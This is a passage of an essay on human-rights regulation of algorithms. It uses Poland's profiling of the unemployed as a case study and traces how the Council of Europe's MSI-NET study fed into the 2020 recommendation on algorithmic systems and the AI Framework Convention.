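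### Ethics as a substitute for regulation

The committee was suspicious of how often people in this debate talked about "ethics". It thought some might be making a "tactical move" to avoid strict regulation by appealing to informal norms, though it accepted that the word might also reflect a need for deeper thought. Even so, it recommended "ethical-by-design" approaches in conclusion 5 and listed voluntary industry standards as promising examples.

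Wagner developed this suspicion in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, which appeared in *Being Profiled*, edited by Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues. He argued that ethics had become an easy alternative to government regulation and that companies could pick whichever principles suited them. He proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously, including outside participation, independent oversight and a guarantee that ethics would not replace human rights. An ethics code that a company writes and enforces by itself would not meet these conditions.

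### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

A Polish system for sorting unemployed people shows what conclusion 2 could have achieved. Wagner named Poland in both drafts, but the body of the final study mentions only "the practice of profiling the unemployed". *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives the fullest account of the system, comparing the ministry's internal documents with the law.

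The Ministry of Labour introduced the system in 2014. Job centres had far too few places on training and employment programmes, and the ministry wanted more control over who got them. A 24-item questionnaire combined information already on file, such as age, sex and education, with answers from an interview. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, used the points to calculate a person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, and assigned the person one of three profiles. People in profile I could get job placement and a few other services, those in profile II could apply for a wide range of help, and those in profile III had almost no access to regular programmes.

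Officials could overrule the software but had to give reasons, and they changed fewer than 4% of profiles. Some influenced the result by adjusting the answers they entered. The committee's worry about rubber-stamping was therefore reasonable, although a low rate of corrections does not prove that officials were wrong to agree with the software.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published a critical report in October 2015. According to the first draft of the study, the foundation found secret rules, arbitrary decisions caused by the limits of the software, and a gap between the system's declared goals and its practice. It also criticised a "presumption of guilt" towards the unemployed, the stigma of being categorised and the risk of discrimination. In its summary, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016), the foundation called first of all for more transparency.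 The ministry had kept the scoring secret, arguing that people would otherwise cheat, and released the documents only after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that the formula was public information.

The documents showed that willingness to work without a contract counted as a sign of readiness for the labour market, although Polish law requires a written contract. More importantly, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal reports that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It had not tried to estimate anyone's chances of finding a job, even though the law required help to be appropriate to people's needs. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It estimated that this would affect the classification of hundreds of thousands of people, although nothing about them had changed.

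The actual shares were quite different from the original target. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote the Panoptykon report, put them at 2%, 65% and 33%. So about a third of unemployed people lost access to most programmes.

Poland's ombudsman challenged the system, and on 6 June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (2018), struck down the provision on personal data. It held that Parliament should have specified in a statute which data officials could use, not left this to a ministerial regulation. The Tribunal let the provision remain in force for another twelve months, and the government withdrew the system in 2019. But the Tribunal also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. The ombudsman had also invoked Article 13 of the Convention, but the Tribunal closed that part of the case without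 deciding it.

Under conclusion 2, the ministry would have had to assess the system's effect on people's rights before introducing it. A competent assessor would have asked what happened to people in profile III, how they could object and what evidence supported the points. There was no such evidence, which should have been enough to stop the launch. The ministry would also have been responsible for the outcome even where an official had approved the profile. It would have faced pressure, but not a firm obligation, to provide an appeal.

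The committee did not say who should carry out the assessment, whether the authority must publish the result, or whether it must abandon a system that fails. The choice of assessor would have mattered a great deal, because a ministry that had chosen its quotas for what it called "practical, economic and strategic considerations" might well have approved its own work. Even publishing the formula would not have revealed the quotas. Unemployed people would have seen the points and cut-offs, but to learn the reason for them, they would have needed to know what goal the ministry had tuned the formula to meet. The committee listed goals among the things that public bodies could disclose, but did not require them to disclose any.

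## Did the study lead to the Council of Europe's later AI rules?

The study led directly to one later text, the 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems, because governments told a new committee to work from it. Its connection to the Council of Europe's AI treaty is much less direct.

A later text may cite the study, or the same people and bodies may have continued the work. Otherwise, the two texts may only contain similar ideas, which is weak evidence of influence because others were proposing impact assessments and transparency before the committee finished writing the study.

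### The new committee's mandate

In Conclusion 9, the members of MSI-NET deliberately asked the Council of Europe to continue the work and develop standards. According to the Council of Europe's report of their last meeting, in September 2017, they agreed to suggest more work "with a view to developing future standard-setting instruments".

The mandate of the next expert committee, MSI-AUT, began on 1 January 2018, almost three months before the study was published. Its first task was to prepare for a "possible standard setting instrument on the basis of the study", according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Human Rights Dimensions of Automated Data Processing*. This is the best evidence that the study influenced the later rules. When MSI-AUT first met, in March 2018, the Council of Europe no longer described the instrument as "possible" and announced that it would produce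 one by the end of 2019.

This does not prove that MSI-NET's request caused the mandate. Senior officials of the organisation attended the September meeting, and the members may have been endorsing an existing plan. Either way, the study became the official starting point.

MSI-AUT also included some people who had been involved in MSI-NET. *Responsibility and AI* (Yeung, 2019) lists its thirteen members. Wolfgang Schulz, who had chaired MSI-NET, was vice-chair, and Tanja Kerševan Smokvina of Slovenia also served on both committees. Gabrielle Guillemin and Joe McNamee, who had attended MSI-NET's last meeting for the campaign groups Article 19 and European Digital Rights, were now members. Ben Wagner, who had drafted the study, was not. The newcomers included Abraham Bernstein, a professor of informatics in Zurich, so MSI-AUT had some of the computing expertise that MSI-NET had lacked.

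The 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries, CM/Rec(2018)2, did not result from the study, although it deals with some of the same problems. MSI-NET wrote the two texts at the same time, and the recommendation came out two weeks before the study. The same thirteen people worked on both, so it is unsurprising that both reject a general duty on intermediaries to monitor content.

### What MSI-AUT produced

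The clearest citation of MSI-NET's work is in MSI-AUT's own study, published in September 2019. Its rapporteur, Karen Yeung, a law professor in Birmingham, wrote that it "builds on the Wagner Study", listed the rights that MSI-NET had examined and referred readers to particular pages.

Yeung asked who should answer for harm when several parties share control of a system, a question MSI-NET had left open. She separated duties to prevent harm from responsibility for harm already done. She compared several legal models, including negligence, strict liability (where the injured person need not prove fault) and compulsory insurance. She concluded that those who profit from using a system must answer for its consequences. She did not think voluntary ethics codes were enough without independent authorities able to investigate and punish.

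Yeung also identified a problem that individual remedies cannot solve. A voter misled by a targeted political message has little reason to go to court over one vote, yet the same messages sent to a whole electorate could threaten an election. In an appendix, she raised the possibility of collective complaints and a new convention on human rights in the digital age. She presented these as matters for discussion, not recommendations.

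MSI-AUT had meanwhile published a draft declaration on manipulation by algorithms, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe drafts Declaration on the Manipulative Capabilities of Algorithmic Processes* reported. The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text, *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers*, on 13 February 2019. In it, the Committee warns of a growing threat to people's ability to form opinions and make decisions independently of automated systems. It asks governments to consider protections that go beyond personal data, hold public debates about where persuasion becomes manipulation, and review their election rules.

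The declaration cites the 2018 recommendation on intermediaries but not the study. Its passage on elections resembles the study's conclusion 3, in which MSI-NET asked for close monitoring of algorithms during campaigns. The declaration also deals with the right to hold opinions, which MSI-NET said it had not explored. On that subject, MSI-NET remarked only that human rights might have to be "extended or reinterpreted" to protect autonomy and agency.

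One of the declaration's main arguments is closer to Yeung's study than to "Algorithms and Human Rights". The declaration warns that systems built to optimise for a goal "inevitably prioritise certain values over others", benefiting some groups and harming others. Yeung makes the same argument in the same phrase, citing her own earlier papers. Her example is a navigation app that finds each driver the fastest route and so sends traffic, noise and fumes through streets whose residents had no say. The 2020 recommendation contains a shorter version of the argument. This part of MSI-AUT's work probably owes more to Yeung than to MSI-NET.

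On 8 April 2020, slightly later than planned, the Committee of Ministers adopted the instrument that governments had ordered, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020). The Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing* lists the recommendation among the committee's results, directly below the instruction to work from the study. The recommendation does not mention the study or MSI-NET. Its preamble refers to the human rights convention, the data protection treaty known as Convention 108 and the United Nations principles on business and human rights. The omission is a weak reason to doubt the link, since an expert study has no authority that governments would need to invoke.

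An undated Council of Europe leaflet connects the study to the recommendation. It cites the study by its document number, introduces the recommendation beside it and repeats several of the study's nine conclusions almost word for word. The study only encouraged redress mechanisms, whereas in the leaflet they "must be in place". The leaflet evidently treats the study and the recommendation as one body of work, but it does not show where the recommendation's wording came from.

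### Other sources of the same ideas

The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments, addressed artificial intelligence and human rights before MSI-NET did. On 28 April 2017 it adopted a recommendation on the subject that called for more transparency, public regulation and accountability of operators. It had commissioned a report from the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society.

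MSI-NET cited that report and seems to have borrowed from it. The institute had written that the human rights debate was "seriously lagging behind" technology and needed to be "strengthened rapidly". MSI-NET wrote in its conclusions that the public debate is "lagging behind technological evolution and must be strengthened rapidly". Yeung quoted the institute's version immediately after summarising the study. A later text that repeats this idea could therefore have taken it from either source.

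Data protection law is a more serious alternative to the study as the source of the idea of impact assessments. The GDPR requires one when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. On 23 January 2017, the committee that oversees Convention 108 adopted guidelines on big data, in which it also asked organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights. MSI-NET knew of these guidelines, because it told states to take them into account in its draft recommendation on intermediaries. MSI-NET's own call for impact assessments was not among the recommendations in Wagner's first draft and came later.

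Alessandro Mantelero, a professor in Turin who had advised the Convention 108 committee on big data and AI, also attended every MSI-AUT meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019). The committee's opinion appears to have changed the recommendation. The draft would have had companies offer people a choice over the use of their data where a system had "potential for significant human rights impacts". The committee objected that readers might infer that no such choice was needed for other systems, and the adopted version omits the restriction. ECNL, a civil society group, reported that the recommendation also incorporated its suggestions, and pointed to passages on lawmaking and impact assessments.

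Data protection law protects only people whose personal data somebody is processing. The 2020 recommendation also covers people whose data a system does not process, such as the residents in Yeung's example. MSI-NET had argued that discrimination in what people are shown and the manipulation of elections raise questions beyond privacy, so its study went through the Convention right by right. If the study shaped the content of the recommendation, it most likely did so by contributing this wider view, although the documents do not prove this.

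### From the recommendation to the treaty

Governments began work on binding rules before the recommendation was finished. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers told a new body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. CAHAI responded with the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study*, dated 17 December 2020. According to Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe publishes feasibility study on developing a legal instrument*, the *Feasibility Study* found that existing rules were not enough and proposed a mix of binding and non-binding instruments.

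CAHAI took its definition of algorithmic systems from the 2020 recommendation. It also described AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend on how people develop and use them as well as on their design. This is very close to MSI-NET's argument for studying the whole decision process, but CAHAI cited the 2020 recommendation for it. On proxy discrimination, which MSI-NET also covered, CAHAI cited a 2018 Council of Europe expert study by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. If these ideas came from MSI-NET at all, they were reaching the drafters indirectly by this stage.

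A third body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty from 2022. Its chair was Thomas Schneider, the Swiss official who had been a member of MSI-NET. Jorge Cancio, a member of MSI-AUT, came from Switzerland's communications office, where Schneider had worked during MSI-NET's mandate. These connections are weak evidence that the study shaped the treaty's content. The chair of a treaty negotiation has to find wording that dozens of governments will accept, and Schneider had been one of thirteen members of a committee whose study somebody else drafted.

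The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. Its preamble cites human rights treaties but no expert study. Ten signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe members. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

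### What the later texts added and dropped

The recommendation fills the gaps on impact assessments that MSI-NET left in conclusion 2. States should assess a system before buying it, during development and throughout its use. Independent experts should review the assessments of high-risk systems, and the public should have access to assessments made by or for states. If an assessment finds a significant risk that nobody can reduce, no public authority should use the system.

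Under the recommendation, independent evaluators should also assess whether a system's goal is lawful and legitimate. The Convention 108 committee thought the goal was a matter for the law authorising the system. The Polish scheme for profiling the unemployed suggests that MSI-AUT was right to keep the requirement, because an evaluator who checked only whether a law allowed the profiling could have missed the ministry's quotas.

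The treaty makes risk assessment a legal obligation but leaves much of the detail to governments. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty does not require every high-risk assessment to be independently reviewed or published. The negotiating committee supplied some of this detail in November 2024 with HUDERIA, a method for assessing these risks. An organisation using it examines the context in which a system will operate, consults the people it may affect, judges how serious and how likely the harms are, plans how to reduce them, and repeats the work as circumstances change. HUDERIA is voluntary, and parties may use other methods.

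Like the study, the later texts name no areas where automation should be prohibited. The recommendation calls for public debate to decide which public services should not be determined by algorithms, and the treaty requires each party to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

On remedies, the recommendation gives people an opportunity to be heard, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, and does not allow them to waive these rights. Courts should remain available when internal complaints fail. The treaty requires accessible and effective remedies, enough information for people to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority. But it ties the duty to provide remedies to what a state's other international obligations already require and to its domestic legal system, and it contains no general right to a human decision. Council of Europe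 members already owe people an effective remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so for them the treaty mainly improves the information people receive.

The largest change in the recommendation concerns private companies. MSI-NET wrote that companies "can" investigate the human rights risks of their systems, and favoured regulatory restraint for the time being. Under the recommendation, companies of any size "must exercise due diligence", and governments should back this with laws and supervision. One chapter sets out what companies should do, such as keeping human reviewers available and publishing figures on complaints. The idea that companies must respect human rights even where a state does not make them do so came from the United Nations principles of 2011, which MSI-AUT cited. The stronger wording is also easier to accept because the recommendation is not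 binding.

Governments were more careful when drafting a binding treaty. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party chooses between applying the treaty's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Two countries that ratify the treaty could therefore treat the same bank's credit-scoring system quite differently.

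The treaty also covers a narrower range of technology. The definition in the 2020 recommendation is wide enough to include software that follows rules written by people. The treaty uses a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate an output. The Polish questionnaire, which gave a fixed number of points for each answer, would probably fall outside that definition, even though it was among MSI-NET's best European examples of software harming people's access to public help.

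The treaty provides less protection than the earlier texts where national security is involved. MSI-NET left out military drones but treated surveillance and counter-terrorism as human rights problems like any others. The 2020 recommendation has no national security exemption and lists policing and border control among the uses of algorithms it covers. Under the treaty, a party need not apply the rules to activities that protect its national security interests, provided the activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit.

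The practical loss is limited for European states, because the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to their intelligence services and people can still complain to the court in Strasbourg. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to that Convention. Even if they ratify the AI treaty, their security agencies will not be subject to the new rules or to the Strasbourg court.
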